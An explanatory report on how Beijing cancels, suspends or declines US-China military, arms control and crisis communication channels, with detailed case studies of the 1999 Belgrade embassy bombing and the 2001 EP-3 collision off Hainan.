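# China's suspension of dialogue with the United States in crises, and what it means for AI channels

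## What channels do Washington and Beijing have, and what does suspending one mean?

China and the United States hold regular talks and maintain emergency links to keep an accident or quarrel from turning into fighting. Most of these date from the late 1990s or after. When relations break down, usually over Taiwan, Beijing often stops some of the talks and sometimes practical cooperation. It did so after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. In August 2022, it responded to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, with eight such measures at once.

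American officials wrote in the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the annual report to Congress from what was formerly the Department of Defense, that China seems to use military engagements as a bargaining tool, to punish or reward the United States. Beijing blames Washington for the suspensions. When it halted arms control talks in July 2024, its Foreign Ministry said the responsibility "fully lies with the US", as DW reported in *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The dispute has also covered AI channels since September 2026, when the two governments agreed on an AI Dialogue and a separate AI incident channel for warning each other of serious accidents.

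### Five kinds of channel

The presidents can call each other on a hotline. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to set it up in October 1997, to make it easier to "confer at a moment's notice", as Clinton said in remarks reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. Their governments signed the agreement in Beijing on 29 April 1998, according to Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database*. Clinton first used the line that May, when he and Jiang spoke for 40 minutes about the nuclear tests in South Asia. It was the first direct phone link between an American president and a Chinese Communist Party chief, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China*. Lower-level channels carry less authority. Haenle (2021) points out in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* that the officials at either end of a crisis line cannot always negotiate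 for their governments.

Military-to-military contacts are the visits, talks, exercises and telephone links between the two countries' armed forces and defence ministries. Haenle, who ran China policy on the White House staff under two presidents, observes that these contacts often suffer most from wider tensions. He counts 41 exchanges in 2014 and fewer than twenty a year in Donald Trump's first term. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. Matching ranks across the two systems causes trouble. In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin reportedly tried three times, without success, to arrange talks with a vice chairman of the commission. Chinese media complained that protocol required him to ask for the defence minister.

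The defence policy talks take place below ministerial level. The Defense Consultative Talks began in December 1997 between a US under secretary of defence and a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) followed in December 2006. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, traces the DPCT to a special dialogue that the two sides held in 2005 to break a deadlock over safety at sea. In the January 2024 round, a US deputy assistant secretary of defence hosted the deputy director of the Central Military Commission's Office of International Military Cooperation.

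The two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed in January 1998. It provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, led by an admiral or general from each side and hosted by each country in turn. Working groups of specialists prepare for the meeting, and either side may propose a special meeting on a particular concern. Topics can include search and rescue and how ships should communicate when they meet. At the annual meeting of November 2024, the chief planner of US Indo-Pacific Command led one delegation and a major general from PLA Navy headquarters led the other, according to IDSA's *China Military Digest* (2024). The latest meeting took place in Shanghai in November 2026, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime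 safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Kan criticizes the agreement because it in effect arranged only for "talking about talking" and included nothing about communication during a crisis. The first joint exercise under it, a search and rescue drill, took eight years of discussion.

Regional commanders can also speak directly. Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command and General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theater Command held a video call in September 2024. Global Times (2024) noted that the call restored the last of the military channels that the two presidents had agreed in November 2023 to reopen. Finally, each embassy has military attachés. The American attachés in Beijing work under strict surveillance and meet officers below the PLA's top level, but attachés handle much of the routine communication, including the arrangements for MMCA meetings.

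Arms control consultations are rare, diplomat-led talks about nuclear weapons and the spread of dangerous technology. Kan records that the two presidents agreed in 2006 to discuss nuclear arms, but the commander of China's missile forces then declined to visit. A round of consultations took place in November 2023, and Beijing refused another in July 2024. By December 2026, the two countries were expected to discuss nuclear risks with Russia, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) indicates.

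Functional cooperation means practical work between agencies, such as fighting drug trafficking, providing legal assistance in criminal cases and returning migrants. Police officers, prosecutors and immigration officials work with their counterparts to produce results such as a criminal case or a deportation flight, whereas a defence dialogue leaves generals better informed. In 2016 the two governments set up a hotline for one area of this work, cybercrime.

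Finance and trade officials conduct the economic talks. The US Treasury launched a Strategic Economic Dialogue in 2006, and by 2009 the two governments were holding a combined Strategic and Economic Dialogue. These talks can continue while the military channels are idle. Haenle wrote that by the summer of 2021, trade officials had spoken by phone several times, but defence officials had not met on crisis management for more than nine months.

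### Scheduled talks and crisis lines

Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) and Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) meetings are scheduled in advance, with agendas and delegations. Crisis lines are for the hours after a collision or a shooting. The two main ones are the presidential hotline and the defence telephone link. Washington formally proposed the defence link in February 2004, the PLA agreed to it in principle in November 2007, and the two sides signed the agreement three months later.

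The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) sets out the rules for the link. For an ordinary call, the side that wants to talk should give 48 hours' notice, and the other should accept or refuse in writing within 24 hours. In a crisis, the caller may skip the notice, and either side may propose someone else if the person requested is unavailable. The rules are voluntary, so a written refusal breaks no promise, and a side that doesn't reply fails only to do something it "should" do.

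Washington and Beijing have not always used the link. The American commander in the Pacific made the first operational call in May 2008, about relief flights to Sichuan after the earthquake there. Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use it in March 2009, when Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships. According to Kan, the PLA agreed to put it to actual use only in May 2011. The Obama administration then began to use it for routine conversations too.

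The two militaries also have a scheduled dialogue about crisis lines, the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. It met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November 2026, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia and a PLA senior colonel led the delegations, which discussed additional channels and quicker ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A successful meeting of this group is evidence that the two militaries will discuss crisis lines when relations are calm, but only weak evidence that anyone will answer a call during a crisis.

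### Cancelling, suspending, postponing, declining, not answering

Officials and journalists often fail to distinguish between these five acts. Cancelling means dropping one visit or meeting without changing the rest of the calendar. Breaking off a visit halfway is similar. Postponing means keeping the event but moving its date. In May 2010 Bill Owens, a retired American admiral, complained that Beijing's reaction to an arms sale had delayed the next round of his unofficial dialogue between retired officers. The round took place in Beijing that October. If no new date is ever set, a postponement amounts to a cancellation.

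A suspension is an announced halt to a whole dialogue or area of cooperation, with no date for its return. The announcement matters because it publicly names the American offence and because someone in Beijing must later decide separately to lift the suspension.

Declining means refusing a particular request, and other business may continue. In November 2024, the PLA turned down a meeting with Austin but sent a delegation to the annual MMCA meeting. Not answering is harder to interpret, because the caller cannot tell a refusal from a delay. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) argue that Chinese officials avoid contact until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

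Even official documents use these labels inconsistently. The Department of War wrote on the same page that the PLA "denied" and "ignored" a call request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in late 2024, though the 2015 rules treat those as different things. The labels also varied for the 2024 arms control talks. American officials told reporters that China had declined a follow-on meeting. Beijing then announced that it had decided to suspend discussion of a new round, as worded in *Arms control consultations with US halted* (Wang, 2024), a report in the state-run *China Daily*. The talks had already stalled, but the announcement publicly gave Taiwan as the reason.

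The MMCA has no clause on suspension. A side that cannot take part must notify the other in writing, and a side that wants to leave must give three months' written notice. So when Beijing suspends MMCA meetings, the agreement stays in force, and the two militaries can resume them without negotiating a new agreement.

### Why Taiwan is the usual trigger

Beijing regards Taiwan, which has its own elected government, as part of China. It does not rule out taking the island by force, and calls the issue one of its "core interests", on which it says it will not compromise. Washington does not recognise Taiwan as an independent state and keeps only unofficial ties with it, but opposes any attempt to change its status by force. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States also supplies Taiwan with weapons for its defence, and the administration must notify Congress of each arms package.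 Beijing holds that these sales violate the one-China principle and the joint communiqués between the two governments, above all that of August 1982 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024*, 2024). Because arms notifications and visits by senior American politicians are public and happen on a known date, Beijing feels bound to respond to them. Disputes over other issues can also prompt a response. In 2014, China suspended its part in a joint working group on cybersecurity after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged links to the PLA.

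### Washington's suspension of 1989

The United States imposed the first long suspension of military contacts between the two countries. On 5 June 1989, after Chinese troops had killed demonstrators in and around Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush announced a halt to arms sales and senior military visits. During the 1980s, when both countries saw the Soviet Union as the main threat, American companies had sold the PLA helicopters and naval engines, and Washington had agreed to four government arms programmes, including one to modernise the electronics of Chinese fighter aircraft. In February 1990 Congress wrote the sanctions into law but allowed the president to waive them. China cancelled the fighter programme that April. Bush closed all four programmes in December 1992, returning Chinese equipment and refunding unspent money.

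Military contacts resumed in November 1993, when Chas Freeman, an assistant secretary of defence, went to Beijing. The break had lasted almost four and a half years, compared with about fifteen months between Beijing's suspension in August 2022 and the agreement to restore military channels. Arms sales did not resume with the talks, and Kan judges that the relationship was never again as close as it had been in the 1980s. Washington has since dropped channels more quietly. The first Trump administration, for example, abandoned a high-level diplomatic and security dialogue in 2019, two years after establishing it.

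### The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996

In May 1995 the Clinton administration gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to visit Cornell University. The commander of the PLA Air Force was touring the United States at the time, and the PLA ended his trip five days early in protest. In July it fired missiles into the East China Sea. In March 1996, in the weeks before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election, it fired more missiles close to two Taiwanese ports, and Washington sent two aircraft carriers.

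Haenle lists the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis among the occasions on which Beijing suspended crisis communications, but the detailed record gives little support for that. The two countries had no hotline to suspend until 1998, and Kan's chronology shows ordinary contacts continuing through the worst months. A senior PLA regional commander met the US defence secretary in Hawaii within weeks of the first missile firings. The head of the US National Defense University toured China in October 1995 and became the first American to see a satellite control centre in Xi'an. In March 1996, while missiles were landing off Taiwan, the Pentagon's health chief was in China to sign a memorandum on military medicine. China did detain and expel American attachés in August 1995 and January 1996. A list of visits that took place will also miss any that Beijing quietly postponed. Still, the record shows a single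 protest and some expulsions, well short of a general halt.

The crisis also produced new channels. When China's defence minister, Chi Haotian, visited Washington in December 1996, the Pentagon gave him a draft of what became the MMCA, and the two sides agreed to hold regular defence talks. A year later, a Chinese naval officer asked Admiral Joseph Prueher, the American commander in the Pacific, what he had been thinking during the crisis, and Prueher replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." Freeman and McFarland note that negotiations on the presidential hotline grew out of the same confrontation.

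## What did Beijing cut after the 1999 embassy bombing?

The presidential hotline was a year old when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. NATO had been bombing Yugoslavia since March over its conduct in Kosovo, a province with a strong independence movement. Beijing opposed the air war from the start and voted with Russia and Namibia in March for a UN resolution to halt it, according to *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a Congressional Research Service report. Chinese newspapers compared Kosovo with Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and officials objected that NATO was setting a precedent by acting without UN approval. Beijing's response to the bombing went well beyond the single curtailed visit and the expulsions of 1995–96.

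### The first two weeks

Shortly before midnight on 7 May, early on 8 May in Beijing, a B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the embassy. They killed three journalists and injured more than twenty other people. The dead were Shao Yunhuan of the Xinhua news agency, and Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, a married couple who worked for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*.

On 8 May, the Chinese government demanded that NATO accept full responsibility, and a vice foreign minister summoned the American ambassador, James Sasser. China also called an emergency meeting of the Security Council. The American representative told the council that NATO was investigating and had not aimed at any embassy, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest Over Attack* (1999). American officials apologised the same day. Defense Secretary William Cohen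 and CIA Director George Tenet issued a joint statement calling the bombing an error, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, with "sincere apologies and condolences".

Demonstrations began that afternoon. Tens of thousands of people gathered outside American and other NATO missions in Beijing and five other cities, throwing rocks and paint. Protesters set fire to the consul general's residence in Chengdu and tried to burn the consulate in Guangzhou. Sasser could not leave the embassy for several days. The protests were Beijing's biggest since 1989, according to RFE/RL (1999). On 9 May, Vice President Hu Jintao said on television that the government "firmly supports and protects" lawful protest, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. State media did not report the American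 apologies until 11 May. Dumbaugh notes that some Western journalists blamed this delay for part of the anger and thought officials had helped organise the protests, while the Chinese government and some Western observers insisted that the anger was real.

Zhu Bangzao, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced the cuts on 10 May. According to the English text of the ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000), China would "postpone" senior military contacts as well as talks on arms control, non-proliferation and international security, and would "suspend" the human rights dialogue. The ministry did not use these terms consistently. Its *Strong Protest* account says China suspended the military exchanges, while its *Military Exchanges Between China and the U.S* (2000) uses "postpone". None of these accounts gave a date for resuming any of the contacts or talks,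 so in practice China had suspended them all.

That afternoon Tang gave Sasser four demands: an open and official apology to China's government, its people and the victims' relatives; a complete investigation; prompt publication of the detailed results; and severe punishment of those responsible. He also said NATO must stop its military operation at once, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2000), but he did not include this in the numbered list. Beijing later demanded compensation as well.

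After the violence at US missions in China, Washington also postponed all official visits to the country, including a trip by Stanley Roth, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, according to RFE/RL's *Yugoslavia* (1999). For a short time, both governments were holding back senior visitors.

Clinton wrote to Jiang on 9 May and apologised again in public the next day. He also reportedly tried several times to phone Jiang, but Chinese officials refused the calls. On 12 May, a special flight brought the victims' ashes and the wounded home, and American missions in China flew their flags at half-mast. Jiang addressed a rally on 13 May, while in Washington Clinton signed a book of condolence in front of the Chinese ambassador. Jiang took Clinton's call on 14 May, six days after the bombing by Beijing time. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone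 Conference* (2000), Jiang said that he had noticed the renewed apology and that the pressing need was for a thorough investigation with public results. Clinton promised to send a personal envoy with the findings.

The delay shows that a leaders' hotline could not make Jiang take a call before he was ready. He had no standing objection to using it. In May 2000 he called Clinton on the hotline to thank him for getting a trade bill through the House of Representatives, Wilkison (2000) reported in *Jiang-Clinton* for Voice of America.

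Some lower-level military contact also continued. A Chinese delegation that included PLA officers toured the United States from 9 to 20 May to discuss air traffic control, and received a briefing at Edwards Air Force Base in California on 18 May. Kan, who lists the trip, also writes that China suspended military contacts, without limiting the suspension to high-level ones. The delegation had arrived a day before the announcement, so it may have stayed only because nobody ordered it home. But the PLA had cut short its air force commander's American tour in 1995 over a much smaller grievance.

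### The American explanation and the settlement

Washington took a month to prepare its explanation. The CIA's *Delegation to Go to Beijing Regarding Chinese Embassy Belgrade Bombing* (1999) records that Roth chaired a planning meeting on 2 June, the day after a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state for political affairs, presented the findings in Beijing on 16 June. His delegation included officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the White House.

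Pickering said that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. An intelligence officer knew its street address but had no map that marked the building, so he estimated its position by comparing street numbers on parallel roads. Soldiers use this method to find their rough location, but it is unfit for aiming bombs. The building he picked was the Chinese embassy. Checks against American databases should have caught the mistake, but the databases still placed the embassy in the old part of Belgrade, which it had left in 1996. Commanders in the United States and Europe also reviewed the target and missed the error. According to Dumbaugh, it was the only target the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign.

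Chinese officials rejected the American explanation that the bombing was a mistake. They argued that the United States must have known where the embassy was, and that it updated its target databases often and kept a separate list of sites to avoid. They also found it inconceivable that every level of review had failed.

The two governments made more progress on compensation. On 30 July, after two rounds of talks in Beijing, Washington agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. American officials called it a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability, and paid it on 25 August. On 16 December, Washington agreed to pay a further $28 million for the embassy, subject to approval by Congress, which later appropriated the money. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to American missions, but only after the United States had paid its share.

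Dumbaugh writes that the December agreement presumed China would stop demanding an explanation, apology or punishment. But Zhu Bangzao repeated the demand for severe punishment when he announced the deal, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reached Agreement on Compensation for the Bombing* (2000).

By then Washington had met most of Tang's original list of demands. Clinton had apologised in public, and officials had investigated. The U.S. State Department had published the text of Pickering's presentation on 6 July as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). Punishment came last, in April 2000, when the CIA reportedly fired one officer and reprimanded six managers. Beijing dismissed this as inadequate, but it had resumed defence talks more than two months earlier, before Washington had punished anyone. Beijing was therefore still pressing the demand in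 public after it had stopped treating it as a condition for talks.

### How the military and other talks returned

China resumed military contacts in steps. In September 1999, it let American warships visit Hong Kong again, having refused them since the weeks after the bombing. On 4 November, Cohen said China had signalled that it was willing to reopen contacts (Diamond, 1999, *China Hints at Possible Talks With U.S. Military*, *Chicago Tribune*). Kurt Campbell, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, and a Marine general from Pacific Command went to Beijing from 19 to 21 November to discuss how to resume them. In early December, the two militaries took part in Hong Kong's annual search and rescue exercise.

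Defence talks resumed in Washington from 24 to 26 January 2000, about eight and a half months after the suspension. Xiong Guangkai, a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff, met Walter Slocombe, the US under secretary of defence for policy, for the third round of the Defense Consultative Talks. They discussed the year's programme of exchanges, Taiwan, missile defence and North Korea. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) plenary met in Hawaii from late May, and US defence secretary William Cohen visited China in July.

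The compensation deal of 16 December came less than six weeks before these talks and may have made it easier for Xiong to travel. But Cohen had reported the Chinese signal six weeks before the deal, so Beijing had probably decided to reopen the channel without waiting to settle the last payment.

While senior defence contacts were suspended, a new dispute over Taiwan broke out. On 9 July 1999, Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state ties", a remark Washington publicly called unhelpful. PLA fighters crossed the centre line of the Taiwan Strait, and in early September a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission personally directed a landing exercise. The tension eased after an earthquake struck Taiwan on 21 September. Nothing in Kan's chronology suggests that the lack of defence talks led to a dangerous encounter, but the talks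 were unavailable when the US and Chinese militaries had new reason to explain their movements to each other.

The arms control talks took longer to resume. In January 2000, China's chief arms negotiator, Sha Zukang, said that Beijing was "not in the mood" for them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Quietly Rekindle Key Discussions* reported that China received an American non-proliferation official in March to prepare for a UN conference. By April, according to the article, China had agreed to restart the bilateral talks after a request from Clinton's national security adviser, and diplomats were still making the arrangements.

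The human rights dialogue had not formally resumed by then. It was already in trouble before the bombing because Washington had decided to sponsor a UN resolution criticising China's record. After the bombing, Foreign Ministry officials refused to take calls from American diplomats about individual prisoners. By April 2000 they were accepting some inquiries again, but nobody the newspaper consulted expected the formal talks to return soon, since Washington was sponsoring another resolution. Beijing lost little by suspending this dialogue, since Chinese officials disliked taking part in it.

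### The trade talks

China was also negotiating its entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which required a market-access agreement with the United States. Premier Zhu Rongji had come close to a deal in Washington in April 1999. The Clinton administration turned down his offer and then angered Beijing by publishing his proposed concessions. After the bombing, Chinese officials hinted that they might withdraw some of them.

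These talks also stopped, although the announcement of 10 May did not mention them. Roth told a Senate subcommittee on 27 May that they had been "on hold at China's insistence" since the bombing (USC US-China Institute, *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing*, 1999). He added that Beijing knew how close the two sides were to an agreement, and warned against hoping that the crisis would win China better terms.

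Ordinary business recovered sooner. By 19 May, a trade delegation of 150 officials and executives from Jiangsu province was in the United States, though without the province's governor, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 20 May 1999* (1999).

The WTO negotiations stopped for about four months and resumed after Clinton and Jiang met in Auckland in September. The two governments signed their agreement in Beijing on 15 November. Campbell arrived four days later to discuss resuming military contacts, and the first defence talks took place more than two months after that.

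Several things made a trade deal possible that autumn. Negotiators had settled most of the terms by April, and China stood to gain secure access to export markets. WTO ministers were due to meet in Seattle at the end of November, which gave both sides a reason to finish. Beijing had never announced a suspension of the trade talks, so it could restart them without publicly lifting one.

The sequence fits the views of American specialists on China in mid-1999, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Recent Chinese Leadership Priorities*. They thought Chinese leaders clearly wanted to preserve valuable economic exchanges, even though American policy in Kosovo and elsewhere had deeply offended them. Some suspected that Beijing was creating uncertainty in Washington to gain an advantage. If so, the pause in the WTO talks was partly a bargaining tactic, and Beijing already had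 a reason to use one after the talks failed in April.

Beijing included trade in its 1999 retaliation, but it stopped the WTO talks quietly and resumed them early. It announced the cuts to military, arms control and human rights talks and took longer to restore them. The most likely reason for the difference is that China badly wanted WTO membership. Membership was an unusually large prize, so routine economic dialogues might not get the same protection. By 4 November, before the trade deal was signed, Beijing had signalled that it was ready to reopen military contacts, so their later return does not show that it placed no value on them.

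## Who stopped talking after the 2001 aircraft collision?

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance aircraft collided off Hainan, an island in southern China, little more than a year after defence talks had resumed. Chinese officials left American calls unanswered in the first hours, and Haenle lists the collision, alongside the Belgrade bombing, among the occasions when they suspended crisis communications. But Kan attributes the restrictions on military contacts that followed to Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary. Those contacts did not fully recover until late 2005.

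In 2001 Beijing left American calls unanswered during the incident, and Washington later imposed most of the restrictions on contact. Unanswered calls deprive the caller of facts when they are most needed, but the silence may end within hours. A suspension of dialogue often begins after the immediate danger has passed and lasts until someone lifts it.

### The collision

American aircraft had flown along China's coast for decades to collect intelligence, and Chinese fighters routinely came up to watch them. The encounters became more dangerous in December 2000. Over the next few months Chinese fighters intercepted 44 American flights, coming within 30 feet six times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (Kan et al., 2001). Washington protested formally on 28 December. A few weeks before the collision Admiral Dennis Blair,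 the American commander in the Pacific, had the American defence attaché in Beijing, Neal Sealock, warn Chinese officers that somebody would get hurt. Blair says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), a collection of participants' recollections, that he never learned whether they passed the warning on.

Tang (2009), in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, writes that American flights became more frequent in the second half of 2000 and came closer to Chinese territory, and that China also protested many times. Both governments were therefore using their channels before the collision, but their complaints did not change what the other side's pilots did.

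At 9:07 on a Sunday morning, a Chinese F-8 fighter flown by Wang Wei struck an EP-3, a propeller-driven US Navy aircraft, about 70 miles off Hainan. The fighter broke up and fell into the sea. Chinese ships and aircraft searched for Wang for two weeks but never found him. The EP-3 rolled over and dropped thousands of feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control. Twenty-six minutes after the collision, he landed at Lingshui, a Chinese naval air base on Hainan. Osborn says nobody answered his emergency calls for permission to land. Armed soldiers surrounded the aircraft, and China detained all 24 people on board.

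Beijing said the EP-3 had suddenly veered into Wang's fighter. American officials said the EP-3 was flying straight and level on autopilot, and that Wang had misjudged his third close pass. The Congressional Research Service found the Chinese version implausible. Wang's wingman claimed that the fighters were about 400 metres away, and at that distance a jet should easily have avoided a slow propeller aircraft.

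### Who called whom

Pacific Command phoned the US embassy in Beijing that Sunday morning. Prueher, who had once wished for a Chinese officer's telephone number, was now the ambassador. He went to the embassy and tried to reach the Foreign Ministry, but it was not accepting his calls. He then phoned Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who already knew about the collision. Powell was calling his officials for advice on how to approach Beijing, as one of them recalls in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016).

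According to Kan, the PLA did not answer or return Prueher's calls either. Time's *Regret May Not Be Good Enough* reported that Powell had trouble reaching anyone who mattered in Beijing. His deputy, Richard Armitage, later confirmed that early high-level calls had failed. He said it was "sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone" when a serious problem came up.

The Foreign Ministry called Prueher at about nine that evening, about twelve hours after the collision, and asked to see him urgently. Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister, accused the Americans of invading Chinese airspace, ramming the fighter and landing without permission, and demanded an apology and reparations. Prueher rejected every point. Beijing made its first public announcement about an hour after the call. Chinese participants at a seminar some years later told Blair that officials hadn't worked out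 what to do.

The silence was not total. The Americans confirmed on the Sunday that the crew were safe, but could not speak to them. Washington quickly had three officials on Hainan: the defence attaché, the naval attaché and a consul from Guangzhou, according to *U.S. Diplomatic Team Seeks Contact With Navy Plane Crew* (2001), a Pentagon news report. Prueher complained to reporters that China had held the crew "incommunicado for over 32 hours" without explanation (The Christian Science Monitor's *Waiting game for US plane*). Sealock met the crew around midnight on 3 April, more than two and a half days after they landed.

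A US-China consular agreement gave China up to four days to report a detention and two more to allow a visit, so the delay was roughly within the limits. Earlier on 3 April, Zhang Wannian, a vice chairman of China's Central Military Commission who was visiting Canberra, had reportedly promised Australia's foreign minister that China would grant access.

President George W. Bush, ten weeks into office, made his appeals in public statements. Some observers thought a private call, perhaps on the presidential hotline, might have produced a quiet deal sooner. Tang, then foreign minister, recalls that calls between leaders were still rare and that diplomats mostly used letters and embassies. Those channels worked during the crisis. Tang exchanged two letters with Powell about Iraq, which he cites as evidence that the two countries always kept ways to consult. Zhou and Prueher held eleven rounds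 of talks between 5 and 10 April. When Prueher suspected that the Foreign Ministry was not passing on his views correctly, he also went through two men close to Jiang Zemin. He had made a point of having tea with both of them before the crisis.

### One letter, two readings

Prueher and Zhou spent the first two days arguing about who had caused the collision. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had worked in Clinton's White House, happened to be in Beijing and told Prueher that the Chinese would never admit fault. With Powell's agreement, Prueher dropped the subject, and the talks turned to the wording of an American letter.

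Beijing wanted Washington to apologise for the collision, the loss of the pilot and the unauthorised landing. It also wanted Washington to admit in its letter that the EP-3 had entered Chinese territory without permission, and to thank China for treating the crew well. Tang describes six drafts of the letter between 5 and 8 April. The first expressed only "concern" for the pilot. The Americans presented the third as final, with Bush's approval, and then revised it after China rejected it. The fourth required China to let the aircraft leave by 7 May, and Beijing refused to accept conditions. The fifth dropped the deadline and used the words "very sorry".

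Prueher delivered the letter on 11 April. He wrote in *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001* (Prueher, 2001) that Bush and Powell had expressed "sincere regret" over the missing pilot and aircraft, and he asked Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He also wrote that the US side was "very sorry" that the EP-3 had entered China's airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not accept blame for the collision, and noted that the full picture of what had happened was still unclear.

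The American government regarded this as an expression of sorrow. Powell had said on television three days earlier that such words could not be read as "an apology, accepting responsibility". But veteran translators who studied the text for Tang concluded that "sorry" was an apology when one government said it to another. The Chinese version used *qianyi*, which can mean either regret or apology, rather than *daoqian*, the formal term Beijing had been demanding. Tang treated the letter as an American surrender after a bitter struggle.

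The ambiguity let both governments claim they had held firm. China released the crew "out of humanitarian considerations", and they flew out on 12 April. Beijing had also demanded an end to reconnaissance flights, but it let the crew go without one. Washington promised only to attend a meeting on 18 April, and acknowledged that China intended to raise the flights there.

Leaders set the terms for ending the confrontation, but Ambassador Prueher and a Chinese assistant foreign minister did most of the negotiating. Their talks succeeded because both men could get answers from people with the authority to settle the matter. Prueher credits Powell's ready access to Bush for the speed of American decisions. Haenle gives the leaders more credit, writing that their direct intervention, rather than working-level crisis channels, ended the confrontation.

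### What the MMCA did

On 5 April the Pentagon suggested that the three-year-old Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) might provide a basis for discussing the collision. Beijing decided against using it for the meeting on 18 and 19 April and ruled out talks between the two militaries. A Pentagon official, Peter Verga, led the Americans at the meeting, but Lu Shumin of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese. The two sides reached no agreement on returning the aircraft.

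Beijing came nearest to closing a military channel over the collision when it declined to use the MMCA for one meeting, a smaller step than suspending the agreement. The choice fitted China's handling of the whole crisis, in which, according to the Congressional Research Service, Jiang and his diplomats took the lead and senior PLA officers spoke later and followed their line. China's defence minister, Chi Haotian, took no public position until 7 April.

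The MMCA set no rules of engagement and did not cover crisis communication, so it could not have helped much in the first hours. The two militaries could have used it to examine the collision afterwards, but Beijing chose another forum. When Tang accepted the letter, he accused the Americans of violating an agreed military safety rule, the May 2000 common understanding on avoiding crises at sea. Yet his government excluded its own military from the meeting that followed a week later.

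After 2001, American officers still struggled to arrange MMCA meetings. The PLA objected to American operations in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Washington holds that military aircraft may fly freely beyond the 12-mile limit of territorial waters, while China considers reconnaissance in the zone an abuse of that right. Kan reports one assessment that such confrontations come from conflicting interests rather than misunderstanding, because the PLA deliberately tries to keep American forces farther away. If so, a better crisis line would probably not have prevented the collision, but Washington could have used one to learn sooner that the crew were alive and what China planned to do with them.

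### Rumsfeld's restrictions

Rumsfeld had begun reviewing military exchanges with China before the collision. He wanted to know whether the PLA was showing American visitors as much as it saw in the United States. On 30 April, with the crew home but the aircraft still on Hainan, a Defense Department memo outlined a suspension of contacts with the PLA, and the White House objected.

Rumsfeld settled for approving contacts case by case. On 8 May he told reporters that he had decided against social contacts and against visits to China by American ships or aircraft, because "it really wasn't business as usual". His deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, told Congress on 8 June that the review of exchanges was continuing and that they would take place "selectively". These rules were less restrictive than the general halt to senior military visits that Washington had imposed in 1989. The collision was not their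 only cause, since Rumsfeld was sceptical enough about the exchanges to review them before it happened.

Meanwhile the two governments argued about the EP-3. American technicians arrived to inspect it on 1 May, and on 7 May the United States resumed reconnaissance flights near China. Beijing then refused to let the aircraft fly home. Tang says the new flights made it unthinkable to let the Americans repair the plane and fly it out. Prueher puts more of the blame on the Pentagon's negotiating style. He says Chinese officials had told him privately that the aircraft could fly out at the end of May, but Rumsfeld's representative then arrived and began dictating terms. The two explanations are compatible, and both men attribute the refusal to American decisions after the crew's release. Each had a reason to defend his own part in the negotiations.

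On 29 May the US embassy announced an agreement to take the aircraft apart. A chartered Russian cargo plane carried the fuselage out of China on 3 July. China asked for about $1 million, including expenses for detaining the crew. The United States offered $34,567, which China rejected.

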